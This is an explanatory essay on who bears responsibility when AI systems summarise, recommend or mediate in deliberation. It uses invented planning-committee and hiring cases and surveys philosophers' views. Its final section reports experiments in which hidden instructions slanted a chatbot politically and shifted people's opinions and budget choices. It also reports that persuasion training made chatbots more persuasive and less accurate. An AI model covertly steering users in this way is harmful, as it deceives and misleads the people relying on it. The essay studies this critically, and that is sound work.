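# Responsibility and governance when AI systems advise or mediate in deliberation

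## What AI advisers and mediators do, and what responsibility means

Deliberation means weighing reasons, alone or with others, to reach a decision. Citizens' assemblies, arbitrators, grant panels and cabinets all deliberate, and some of them now use AI systems to help. An AI adviser gives a decision-maker information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. An AI mediator works between the members of a group, summarising, reformulating or combining what they say. A mediator that takes part in a live discussion by asking questions, recapping and prompting is called an AI facilitator. In each case a person still votes, signs or rules, but it remains unclear how much the system has already shaped the decision and who is responsible for that influence.

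In an invented example, seven councillors on an English council committee have to decide whether a family may build a two-storey extension behind a terraced house. Sixty neighbours have sent comments, and no councillor has read them all. Each councillor has a one-page AI-written summary of the comments and a second page on which the same system lists the relevant planning policies and recommends approval. According to the summary, residents worry about parking and loss of light, and some welcome larger family homes. The woman next door, who is housebound, wrote that the extension would darken the one room she lives in. The summary covers her comment only as "loss of light". The committee talks for ten minutes and approves the extension by five votes to two.

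The committee is fictional, but tools of both kinds exist. In May 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) began testing a prototype called Augmented Planning Decisions with planning officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. It sorts incoming applications, summarises key information and gives the officer an initial assessment to consider, according to Housing Today's *New AI prototype being piloted by three councils*. It is meant to cut the time for a home-extension application from eight weeks to four. In *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), MHCLG promised that "the planning officer remains the key decision maker". Councils have also piloted another tool, PlanAI, on residents' comments about local plans. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) recommends it only with professional oversight. Both tools serve officers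 rather than councillors, though planning committees commonly work from officers' reports.

### The roles, and where each can change a decision

A system that informs gives the decision-maker facts, such as which policies apply, how tall the wall will be and how much daylight the neighbour will lose. The philosopher Jannik Zeiser calls such systems descriptive in *Owning Decisions* (2024). One of his examples is a medical program that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. Doctor and patient still choose whether to remove the mole, watch it or leave it alone, but the developers have already influenced that choice by deciding what exactly the program should detect, which cases to include in its data and whether its output should meet some standard of fairness. In the planning case, the system's developers might have it flag a loss of daylight only above a certain threshold. The system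 would then not alert the committee to a loss just under that threshold.

A recommendation goes further because, as Zeiser points out, it presupposes an aim, a view of which means are acceptable and some way of weighing drawbacks against benefits. Recommending approval implies that the family's extra bedroom matters more than the neighbour's light. Developers can train a system to make recommendations using earlier decisions, as with some medical systems that predict which therapy other physicians would have chosen. Its recommendations then reflect the priorities of those earlier decision-makers, and possibly none of the people deliberating know what those priorities were.

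A summary can change a decision by leaving information out. The councillors could not weigh the neighbour's illness because they never learned of it. MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a partial remedy that Greater Cambridge's planning service has tried. Its tool summarises each comment as the respondent submits it, and the respondent can amend the summary. This protects individual comments, but it does not prevent omissions when sixty short summaries are condensed into one page.

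If the committee had met the neighbours online with an AI facilitator, its influence would have come through the conversation itself. A facilitator can draw out a quiet speaker. It can also ask one person a follow-up question and not another, or describe a point as settled while someone still objects.

Drafting a common position means writing a text that the whole group might accept. The wording determines what the group is taken to have agreed, and the group cannot choose a compromise that the system never drafts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use such a tool. A human mediator can edit its drafts before the group sees them, or the tool can act as the mediator on its own. When the tool works alone, the first people to check the text are the group members, whose views it may have distorted.

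*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) divides the field differently, into moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. A debating system contributes its own opinions or asks questions that challenge an emerging consensus. *Agora* (2026) reports a list by McKinney of eleven possible uses in citizens' assemblies alone, from agenda-setting to consensus statements. These assemblies are groups of residents whom organisers usually choose by lot. Actual products mix roles. The committee's system informed, summarised and recommended within two pages, and a summary that ends "on balance, residents would accept the scheme" effectively recommends it.

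### The parties, and why deliberation matters to them

The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the system. The deployer is the organisation or official that puts it to use in a particular process, here the council. The committee is the human decision-maker. The residents who commented are participants. The people affected include the neighbour, the family, residents who never commented, and whoever buys the house next door in ten years. In a citizens' assembly that adopts its own recommendations, participants and decision-makers are the same people.

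Real projects can involve many organisations. The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026) reports an £8.2 million contract for Augmented Planning Decisions and names Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British firm Faculty as partners. The ministry pays for the tool, but its digital planning team and a government AI unit also work on it, and the three councils testing it help shape the design. If the finished tool favoured approvals, a resident could ask at least five organisations why.

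The neighbour has to live with a result she opposed. Theorists of deliberative democracy explain why she might still regard it as legitimate. They hold that a vote is legitimate only if people first exchanged reasons that those subject to the decision could accept as reasons, in a discussion that wealth and rank did not distort. The political scientist James Fishkin lists five conditions for such a discussion: accurate information, answers to each side's arguments, representation of the main positions, sincere weighing of the arguments, and equal consideration of an argument whoever makes it.

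AI can undermine several of these conditions. A poor summary gives participants less information, and councillors who read a recommendation instead of the arguments do not weigh those arguments themselves. Tessler and colleagues add that language models may predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English less accurately, which threatens equal consideration. They also see possible benefits, such as an AI coach that helps less articulate participants make their case.

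### Three senses of responsibility

Calling the committee "responsible" for the extension can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces part of the distinction to the philosopher Gary Watson, who separated attributability from accountability in 1996. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that answerability is a further form of responsibility, and Zeiser applies all three to AI.

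- Attributability: the decision expresses a person's own value judgements.
- Answerability: the person can explain and justify the decision to others.
- Accountability: others may fairly blame or sanction the person for the decision. Fairness normally requires that the person knew what they were doing and had control over it.

Attributability concerns who or what gave the bedroom more weight than the neighbour's light. A councillor who has thought about it and believes that family housing comes first can call the decision her own, whatever the system recommended. A colleague who voted yes because the system recommended approval has expressed very little judgment of his own about light or housing. If the developer trained the system on past cases, the weighing behind his vote may come from planning officers who have since retired.

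A week later the neighbour writes to ask for reasons. The committee's chair can quote the policy and the recommendation but doesn't know why the system treated the loss of light as minor. The planning officer who put the papers together had no vote, but she is the most answerable person involved because she knows the daylight rules and could properly justify the decision.

Blame may fall on someone else. Suppose the head of planning had told staff not to spend time checking summaries against the original comments. The councillors did not know this and had no reason to suspect it, so it would be harsh to blame them for missing a comment they never saw. The head of planning knew the summaries were not being checked and had control over that. If the chair had also known and had held the vote anyway, she would share the blame without being any better able to explain the recommendation. Zeiser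 notes that different senses of responsibility can apply to different people in ordinary life too, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision. Some philosophers go further and hold that AI can leave a responsibility gap, where someone should be responsible for an outcome but nobody meets the conditions.

Smith (2012) rejects the three-way division. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, she argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, attributability without answerability is not responsibility, and accountability is answerability in cases where someone has violated a specific obligation to others. She and Shoemaker disagree, for example, about a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks the mother's love reflects on who she is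 even though it is based on no reasons she could defend. Smith replies that it is based on reasons in the history she and her son share, but Smith concedes that she sees no way to settle the disagreement.

Authors also use the terms differently. Shoemaker ties attributability to character and answerability to judgement, while Zeiser uses value judgements as an approximation of character. Some scholars of public administration treat answerability as part of accountability, in which a parliament or court demands a justification from an official and can impose sanctions.

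When people make decisions with AI, the number of kinds of responsibility probably matters less than the dispute suggests. Even if Smith is right, "whose judgement was it?", "who can justify it?" and "whom may we blame?" can have different answers and call for different remedies. A clear explanation from the developer would help the chair reply to the neighbour, but a councillor who never formed a view would still not have one. Fining the council would not give the neighbour reasons for the decision.

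### Where a system's tendencies come from

A disposition is a stable tendency in a system's output, such as playing down personal hardship across hundreds of summaries. A single summary that does this is an error. If a disposition measurably shifts what people decide, the result is steering, whether or not anyone intended it.

Some dispositions start in the training data. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and attitudes common in the text tend to become likely in the output. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political stances in training documents with those that models express, and linked the models' leanings to the data.

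Developers then tune the model in a stage called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, and often have people compare pairs of answers and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Both the raters' tastes and the developer's guidelines for them can influence the result. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) attribute models' favouritism between countries to this stage. They gave models short stories of disputes between two states, asked which side had acted more justifiably, and compared each model's answers before and after post-training.

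These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Ceron and colleagues studied stances on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and foreign policy, and found a correlation between the data and the models' leaning, which does not prove that the data caused it. Bladon and Bent studied quarrels between states and acknowledge that untuned models may have leanings that a multiple-choice test does not reveal. The source of a leaning still matters for responsibility. The developer is responsible for both pretraining and tuning, but can more easily explain a set of rating guidelines than the contents of a large part of the web.

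The deployer adds instructions. A council might tell the system to keep to "material planning considerations", the matters that English law allows a planning authority to weigh, and that phrase alone could lead it to leave out the neighbour's illness as a personal circumstance. The deployer may also choose the documents the system works from. Tessler and colleagues suggest giving a mediator balanced, pre-vetted material, so someone would have to vet it.

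When a system merges many opinions, the rule for combining them also affects the result. Suppose a mediator has drafted two statements for five neighbours and predicts how each neighbour will score them out of ten. Statement A gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1. Statement B gets 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. A utilitarian rule, which counts everyone equally and picks the highest total, selects A by 37 to 34. A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the least satisfied person's score and selects B by 6 to 1. The model and the opinions are the same in both cases, so the different result comes from the rule alone. Tessler and colleagues regard this rule as a transparent way to control whose views count, since anyone can read it and argue about it much more easily than they could a trained model.

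The last source is the interface. Designers decide whether the recommendation comes before or after the evidence, whether the original comments are one click away, and when people see the AI's output. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial by a Stanford University research funder in which reviewers assessed proposals in the usual way. Key decision-makers saw the AI reports only afterwards, shortly before they settled the shortlist. People who have already formed a view can compare it with the AI's assessment.

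How far a disposition turns into steering depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people with this bias overlook problems the system fails to flag and act on advice that is wrong. It attributes the bias to mental shortcuts and to the belief that the machine is the better judge, and says its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adds that staff may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will later prove right. The French data protection authority, CNIL, warns of the opposite problem in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), where people reject a system's suggestions on principle. Automation bias could explain why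 a councillor followed the word "approve", but not the missing comment, which even a sceptical reader of the summary would not have found. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is in effect deciding on its own, and to supervise it accordingly.

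## A recruiter who follows a recommendation: is anyone responsible?

Zeiser uses an invented recruiter, Susan, to show how someone can make a decision, even with accurate information, without it being fully hers. Susan has one job to fill at a large company and more applications than she has time to read. If she read them all, she would look for gender balance and diversity, though she would sometimes put team spirit or a specialist skill first. She would like signs of a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics. Instead, she uses software that ranks the applicants by useful skills and recommends the most promising. She knows roughly how it works, but not how it weighs work experience against education or other skills, or how diversity affects the score.

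A made-up example shows how much a hidden weight can matter. Suppose two applicants remain, Nadia and Tom. The software gives Nadia 9 out of 10 for experience and 5 for teamwork, and gives Tom 6 and 9. If experience makes up 70% of the total, Nadia wins 7.8 to 6.9. If the two count equally, Tom wins 7.5 to 7. The order flips when the weight on experience drops below about 57%. Even if all four scores are accurate, Susan might hire Nadia when she would have picked Tom on her own.

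### Whose values chose the candidate?

When Susan goes through the applications herself, the choice is attributable to her because it expresses what she values as a recruiter. When she follows the ranking, the choice expresses values that other people built into the software, perhaps without noticing.

Zeiser calls this an attributability gap and sets two conditions for it. The tool has to presuppose values that significantly influence the outcome, and the person using it must not have endorsed those values as her own. The gap differs from automation bias because the software may have made no error for her to miss.

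Suppose the hidden weights happen to match Susan's own. Zeiser still denies that the decision is fully hers, because she had no insight into what the software was rewarding. He draws on the philosopher Robin Zheng's work on implicit bias, which distinguishes people who would endorse the influence of their bias if they knew about it from people who would not. The comparison doesn't quite support him. Susan would endorse the weights if she saw them, which is enough for Zheng's distinction, but Zeiser requires that she actually have seen them.

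Susan probably couldn't state her own weights, since few people who read CVs could say whether experience counts for 50% or 60% in their judgement. But when she reads the applications herself, the weighing is hers even if she can't put a number on it. When she uses the software, someone else has done the weighing, and she can only make it hers by looking at it and agreeing.

### Showing the weights, changing them, or leaving them out

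One remedy is to let Susan see the values in the tool so that she can endorse or reject them. A common technique is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example, one and a half more points for experience would have put Tom first. Susan learns from this that experience mattered a great deal, but not whether it should have. Zeiser makes the same point about heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a medical system but do not show whether it was reasonable to rely on those parts, which a doctor needs to know.

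Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that if a tool uses hundreds of variables and each contributes a little, an explanation that picks out three of them may mislead. Developers can train a second model to explain the first, but its explanations may be plausible without matching what the first model computed. Where possible, Zeiser prefers systems simple enough for users to interpret from the start.

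Seeing the weights doesn't help Susan much if she disagrees with them and can't change them, so Zeiser's next remedy is to let her adjust the tool. He borrows a classification of algorithmic assistants that ranges from those that carry out a user's stated choices, through those that offer a menu of preferences, to those that predict preferences from the user's data. He favours stated or selected preferences. Software trained on Susan's last hundred hires might predict her choices very well, but she would not have endorsed the preferences it inferred, and it might reproduce habits she would be ashamed of.

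Customisation has a limit, because Susan hires on behalf of a company and under employment law. A recruiter who set the software to mark down mothers would fully own the resulting decisions, but that wouldn't make them fair.

The last remedy is to keep value judgements out of the tool. The software could list each applicant's years of experience, qualifications and test results, and leave Susan to weigh them. Zeiser thinks this avoids the most obvious problems, but the tool would still contain its developers' choices, as his mole-classifying program does. Somebody has to decide whether years spent freelancing or caring for a parent count as experience. He cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made the most mistakes on women with darker skin, largely because of unrepresentative data. Correcting the data means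 deciding what a representative set of faces looks like, which involves views about past injustice and human diversity.

How Susan gathers facts also expresses her character. Before she relies on a test, a careful recruiter checks whether it disadvantages any group. If she uses a supplier's test without knowing how the supplier checked it, she leaves part of that work to the supplier. Zeiser accepts that everyone does this to some extent, as when doctors rely on published studies. He thinks machine learning may be worse because designers make many choices by intuition and don't always record them. He concludes that attributability is probably a matter of degree.

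That makes his theory more believable but harder to apply. Zeiser doesn't say how much of a decision has to be Susan's, or which decisions need this kind of ownership. Few people would care whose values determined which of twenty suitable candidates got a temporary warehouse job. They might care a lot if a judge or an arbitrator were deciding, and courts sometimes have to rule on whether an arbitrator has delegated a judgement that the parties entrusted to the arbitrator.

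### The older argument about machines that act

Philosophers discussed responsibility gaps long before Zeiser, but mostly in relation to machines that act by themselves. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* retells one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns how to keep waiting times short. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually work well, but can no longer predict what a lift will do in a particular situation. Matthias concluded that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Oimann and Tollon, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*). The machine is not a moral agent either, so nobody is left to blame.

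Susan's software has no effect until she acts on it. She can ignore the ranking or phone a candidate near the bottom of the list, so she has much more control than the lift manufacturer, but she lacks knowledge. Kozlovski discusses a harder version of her case, from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a hiring executive, rejects an applicant called April because an accredited system recommends it. Although the system is biased against Black women, Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses, because he didn't know he was discriminating, can't explain why the system did, and expressed no prejudice of his own.

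Herbert's innocence doesn't prove that there is a responsibility gap, because someone else may be at fault. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy means that nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is clearly to blame because she was negligent. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone took reasonable care, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to identify such cases. If the company that sold Herbert's system never tested it for racial bias, there is no gap in his case.

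Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps would matter much. He argues that people would still have an incentive to be careful, because they could still be blamed for carelessness. This is his reply to the common worry that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody can be blamed for it.

Champagne objects that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem, because a gap in responsibility, like a calamity, is bad by definition. This is partly a disagreement about words. Königs had already said that if a gap is defined as existing only where somebody ought to be held responsible, he would deny that gaps exist. Champagne's reply about incentives is stronger. He argues that developers can't take precautions against a machine whose choices they can't foresee, but he restricts this to machines with something like free will, which ranking software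 lacks.

Königs's argument is therefore convincing in Susan's case, but it covers only blame. Suppose the software company tested the system properly, Susan's employer checked the tests, and Susan used the system as instructed. Then nobody did anything wrong, but Nadia still has the job because experience counted for 70%, a figure that nobody at Susan's company chose or knows about.

### Many people who owe an answer

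In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argued that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks this is because the driver owes the parents an answer, even though he doesn't deserve blame. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this "strict" answerability because it requires no fault.

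Many people who build and use AI meet both conditions, and one of Kiener's examples is the obligation to guard against a hiring algorithm that discriminates. He also rejects the idea that each person bears less responsibility when more people are involved. If two people each contribute to a crash, both are fully answerable for it. The size of a contribution can affect how strong someone's duty to answer is, or whom the victim should approach first, but not whether the duty exists. This creates a dilemma, because demanding answers from dozens of engineers, testers and managers is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener doesn't claim to have solved it, but he suggests that a suitable person could volunteer to answer, which would make it fair to turn to that person.

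If Susan's software discriminated against Tom, Kiener's view would give Tom a claim against Susan, her employer and the developers. The view would be less useful if Tom lost only because the software gave unusual weight to experience, since losing a fair competition is not obviously a harm that recruiters have to prevent. The answers Kiener's view requires can also be very short. The lorry driver may only need to say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Susan could say the same to Tom, and he would still not know why he lost.

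Kiener and Zeiser mean different things by answerability. Kiener mainly means a duty to give an answer, while Zeiser means the ability to explain and justify the decision. Susan may well have the duty without the ability. Philosophers who follow Shoemaker would reject even the duty, because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident doesn't reflect his.

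### Blaming the software

Perhaps the software itself can be responsible. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that it can, in the sense of attributability. They compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit and runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would take time, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi that does the same thing for the same reason. Travis is blameworthy because he doesn't care about the man's life, and they argue that Tesber is blameworthy too.

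Their argument relies on a theory that an agent cares about something if it has an intrinsic desire for it, meaning one that doesn't depend on a further desire. On one account of desire, a system wants something if representing that thing as achieved makes its learning mechanism more likely to reinforce whatever led to it. Some AI systems learn this way. Tesber wants profit in this sense but has no desire to avoid killing people. If its designers had given it that desire, which they could easily have done, it would have stopped. The missing desire therefore explains the killing, and on this theory that is enough for blame.

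Whether Susan's software qualifies depends on how it works. A model that learned from old hiring records and never changes afterwards is unlikely to qualify on that account of desire. If the software adjusts itself whenever a recruiter accepts a recommendation, it could count as wanting recruiters to accept its recommendations, and as lacking any desire to treat applicants fairly. Tom could then justifiably call the ranking callous. Altehenger and colleagues think such blame is useful because it lets people protest and start a conversation about what went wrong.

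They also acknowledge that their theory of blameworthiness is controversial, and that being blameworthy in this sense doesn't make a system punishable or oblige it to explain itself. Finding the software blameworthy wouldn't help Susan either, because if the values behind the choice belong to the software, they are not hers, which was Zeiser's original complaint.

### Who gets the blame in practice

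People may blame Susan anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Susan could be blamed this way because her name is on the rejection letter and the software supplier can say that its product only made a recommendation.

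Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested how people divide responsibility between a human and an AI assistant that only advises. They asked 746 online participants to read one version of a story. In the story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The versions differed in whether the driver's AI assistant was on or off, whether it gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and whether there was a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. In a follow-up, 194 other people read the crash version with a warning system that did not use AI.

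The table shows how the average responsibility ratings changed when the assistant was on rather than off.

| Story | Driver | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, no crash | −43 | +137 |
| Assistant without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

People held the driver less responsible when an AI assistant was helping and gave the assistant some of the responsibility, even though they described it as a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. In the crash story with the AI switched on, the driver's responsibility score was still 68 points higher than the assistant's. Elish's idea fits that large difference, but not the drop in the driver's responsibility when the AI was involved.

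Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. The evidence is stronger for the assistant's ratings than for the driver's. The AI assistant's responsibility rating rose by 47 points when it was on, while the ordinary tool's did not rise. But the driver's rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary tool, which is not very far from the 28-point fall with AI, although the 17-point fall was not significant in the researchers' statistical model. Any helpful warning system might therefore take a little responsibility off the driver. The study also used a single driving story, so it does not show how people would judge a recruiter, and the researchers want it repeated in other fields and cultures before anyone generalises.

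Even a perfect survey of opinion about Susan would not settle whether she is responsible. Oimann and Tollon describe a long-running disagreement about how responsibility relates to blame. Some philosophers think that responsibility comes first and that blame is appropriate only if it matches the facts, such as what a person knew and controlled. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think that practices of blaming and praising are what make people responsible. Defenders of the second view usually add that a reaction has to be fitting, so toddlers would not become responsible even if most people started blaming them.

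In the driving experiment, participants rated the active AI assistant 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver didn't, although the assistant only gave warnings. An employer could use such results to predict whom rejected applicants will be angry with, but the results don't show whether that anger is fair.

### Is it enough to keep a human in control?

Organisations often respond to these worries by promising that a human will make the final decision. Critics of autonomous weapons pointed out that a person can nominally supervise a machine without any real chance to intervene, and began to ask for "meaningful human control". In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a philosophical theory with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system, including the people and organisations around it, to respond to the relevant moral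 reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

Tracing would rule out using Susan as a crumple zone. As Kozlovski explains, a company can't meet the tracing requirement by arbitrarily naming someone responsible. That person needs suitable training, and the system has to make it practically possible for them to act on their responsibility. A line in the staff handbook saying that recruiters are responsible for all hiring decisions would not be enough.

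Tracking is less helpful. Zeiser objects that the theory doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track. Software that followed widely accepted principles of good hiring might pass the test while overriding everything distinctive about Susan's judgement.

Kozlovski's own criticism is that reasons often fail to settle what to do. He uses Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, and it would be strange to call them exactly equal. The choice between Nadia and Tom could be like that. If so, there is no correct weight for experience, and the software's scores of 7.8 and 6.9 make the choice look more precise than it is. An explanation won't fix this, because "Nadia has more experience" is a good reason to hire her but doesn't show why her experience should count for more than Tom's teamwork.

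This matters more for ownership than for blame, since even a brief explanation can reveal that a system used a bad reason such as ethnicity. Kozlovski cites Ruth Chang, who thinks that people shape who they are by committing to one option when the reasons don't favor any one option. If Chang is right, close calls are where Susan's character as a recruiter would show most, and also where she has least reason to challenge a recommendation, because it is always defensible. The software could flag such cases and leave them to her. Kozlovski notes that this could make it far less useful if close calls are common, and how common they are still needs research.

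### A panel of five

Now suppose that a panel of five makes the appointment by vote, with the same ranking and the same two finalists. Königs deliberately leaves such cases aside, because group decisions were a problem for theories of responsibility long before AI. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, rather than assign responsibility to the person at the top or only to the group.

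Software adds to the number of contributors. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* uses the phrase "the problem of many things" for cases where technologies and objects, as well as people, make it harder to identify who is responsible. On Thompson's approach, the manager who bought the ranking software without asking about its weights would bear some responsibility, and so would a panel member who read only the ranking. A member who read every application and argued against the ranking would bear much less.

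Zeiser wrote about a single decision-maker, and it is not obvious whose endorsement would count on a panel. Suppose the five members, if asked, would give experience a weight of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%. Nadia comes first for anyone who gives it more than about 57%, so she would win by three votes to two. The software also recommends Nadia, but it uses a weight of 70%, which none of the five would have chosen.

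If all five had to endorse the values in the tool, almost no panel could own a decision it made with AI. Requiring only a majority for the result is too lax, because it treats a coincidence as agreement, which Zeiser refuses to do even for Susan. Letting the chair endorse the weights for everyone is simple, but the other four would then be voting on a ranking that expresses her priorities.

The panel could instead discuss the weights before anyone opens an application, settle on 60%, and set the software accordingly. This is Zeiser's customisation carried out by a group. Four members would be working with a figure they didn't prefer, but all five would have had a say in it and could explain where it came from. But people often find out what they care about by comparing real candidates, and a panel that meets Tom might decide that it had undervalued teamwork. It would therefore need to be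 able to reopen the question and to record that it had done so.

None of this helps with applicants the panel never sees. If the software cut two hundred applications to ten, its weights settled most of the outcome before the discussion began, and the members could only find that out by reading some of the rejected applications. If Tom asks the panel why he lost, Kiener would say that each member owes him an answer, including the two who would have to tell him they thought he should have got the job.

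## Politically slanted advisers and the US rule on neutral models

An AI adviser can favour one side in politics without anyone having chosen that, just as nobody at Susan's company chose the weight its software put on experience. Experiments show that such a slant can change people's opinions and how they would spend public money. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Before making political choices, each person talked to a randomly assigned liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden instructions to every message. They told participants only that they would be using AI language models, and explained the deception afterwards.

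To check that the instructions worked, the researchers gave all three versions the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The slanted versions scored as intended. The neutral version scored as centrist and declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, while the conservative version declined on 6% and the liberal version on none.

### Opinions and a city budget

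The first task used four topics that few people know much about. Conservatives usually support two of them, covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage) and a foreign policy of acting alone. Liberals usually support the other two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Each participant got one topic of each kind and rated each on a seven-point scale before and after asking the chatbot about it.

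On the conservative topics, talking to the conservative version rather than the neutral one multiplied Democrats' odds of a more conservative shift by about 2.7. The liberal version a little more than doubled the odds of a more liberal shift in both parties. The largest effects were on the liberal topics, where the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift in both parties.

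Some combinations had no detectable effect. Republicans did not become more supportive of conservative topics after talking to the conservative version, probably because they already supported them. On the liberal topics, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had also moved both parties in a liberal direction.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, got feedback from the chatbot, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the fund, for people whose adviser was slanted against their own party.

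| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative adviser | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal adviser | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

With a fund of $10 million, each group would have moved about $840,000 from its own side's priorities to the other's. These figures compare people's first and final budgets, so they may include some change that any adviser would have caused. Fisher and colleagues therefore compared the slanted advisers with the neutral one, separately for each party and each budget line. Twelve of the sixteen comparisons were statistically significant, but the one for the extra money Democrats gave to public safety was not.

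### What protected people, and what didn't

Party loyalty gave people little protection, even though the conversations averaged only five messages. Noticing the slant didn't visibly help either. Of the people with a slanted adviser, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. However, the researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also asked about bias only after the conversation, which could have affected what people noticed.

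Fisher and colleagues are more hopeful about knowledge of AI. Participants said whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population, and among Democrats, those who said "more" were less influenced on the conservative topics. Two budget results showed the same pattern but were borderline. The researchers call this hypothesis-generating, yet they suggest that educating users may be a more robust solution than relying only on changes to the models. One clear result based on self-rated knowledge can't support that suggestion.

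The content of the budget conversations may explain why suspicion helped so little. The researchers had GPT-4 label the chatbots' persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, and found no significant difference between the versions, but the versions emphasised different things. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. These are all legitimate concerns for a mayor, so a mayor could check every sentence, find nothing false, and still have heard only one side's concerns.

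The chatbot's slant makes it harder to say whose decision the budget was. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and a Democrat who then cut education might sincerely endorse the reasons she had heard. Zeiser's test depends on whether she has endorsed the values in the tool. She would have endorsed the values it mentioned, but she had no chance to notice that someone had instructed it to play down the others.

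### From planted slants to ordinary models

Fisher and colleagues showed that a strong slant can steer people, but they planted it in one old model and measured its effect immediately, so their results don't show how much a current product steers people or for how long. *Large Means Left* (2025), a study of models' alignment with German parties, found a left-leaning bias in ordinary models. The bias was stronger in larger and newer models and varied with the language of the question. Whether a model was Chinese made no significant difference. The study did not measure whether the bias had influenced any voters, so neither study shows how far an ordinary model's slant moves a real decision.

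In much larger experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how to make chatbots more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more so. These gains are relative, so a 51% gain would increase a 10-point shift in opinion to about 15 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less.

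The methods worked by getting models to produce more information, quickly and strategically. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion systematically reduced accuracy. People who hear many specific claims may therefore be hearing more false ones.

Responsibility depends partly on who can use these methods. Developers do most post-training, but any deployer can write instructions, and Fisher and colleagues used only instructions to create their slanted advisers. A council could therefore buy a balanced model and quickly make it slanted by changing its instructions.

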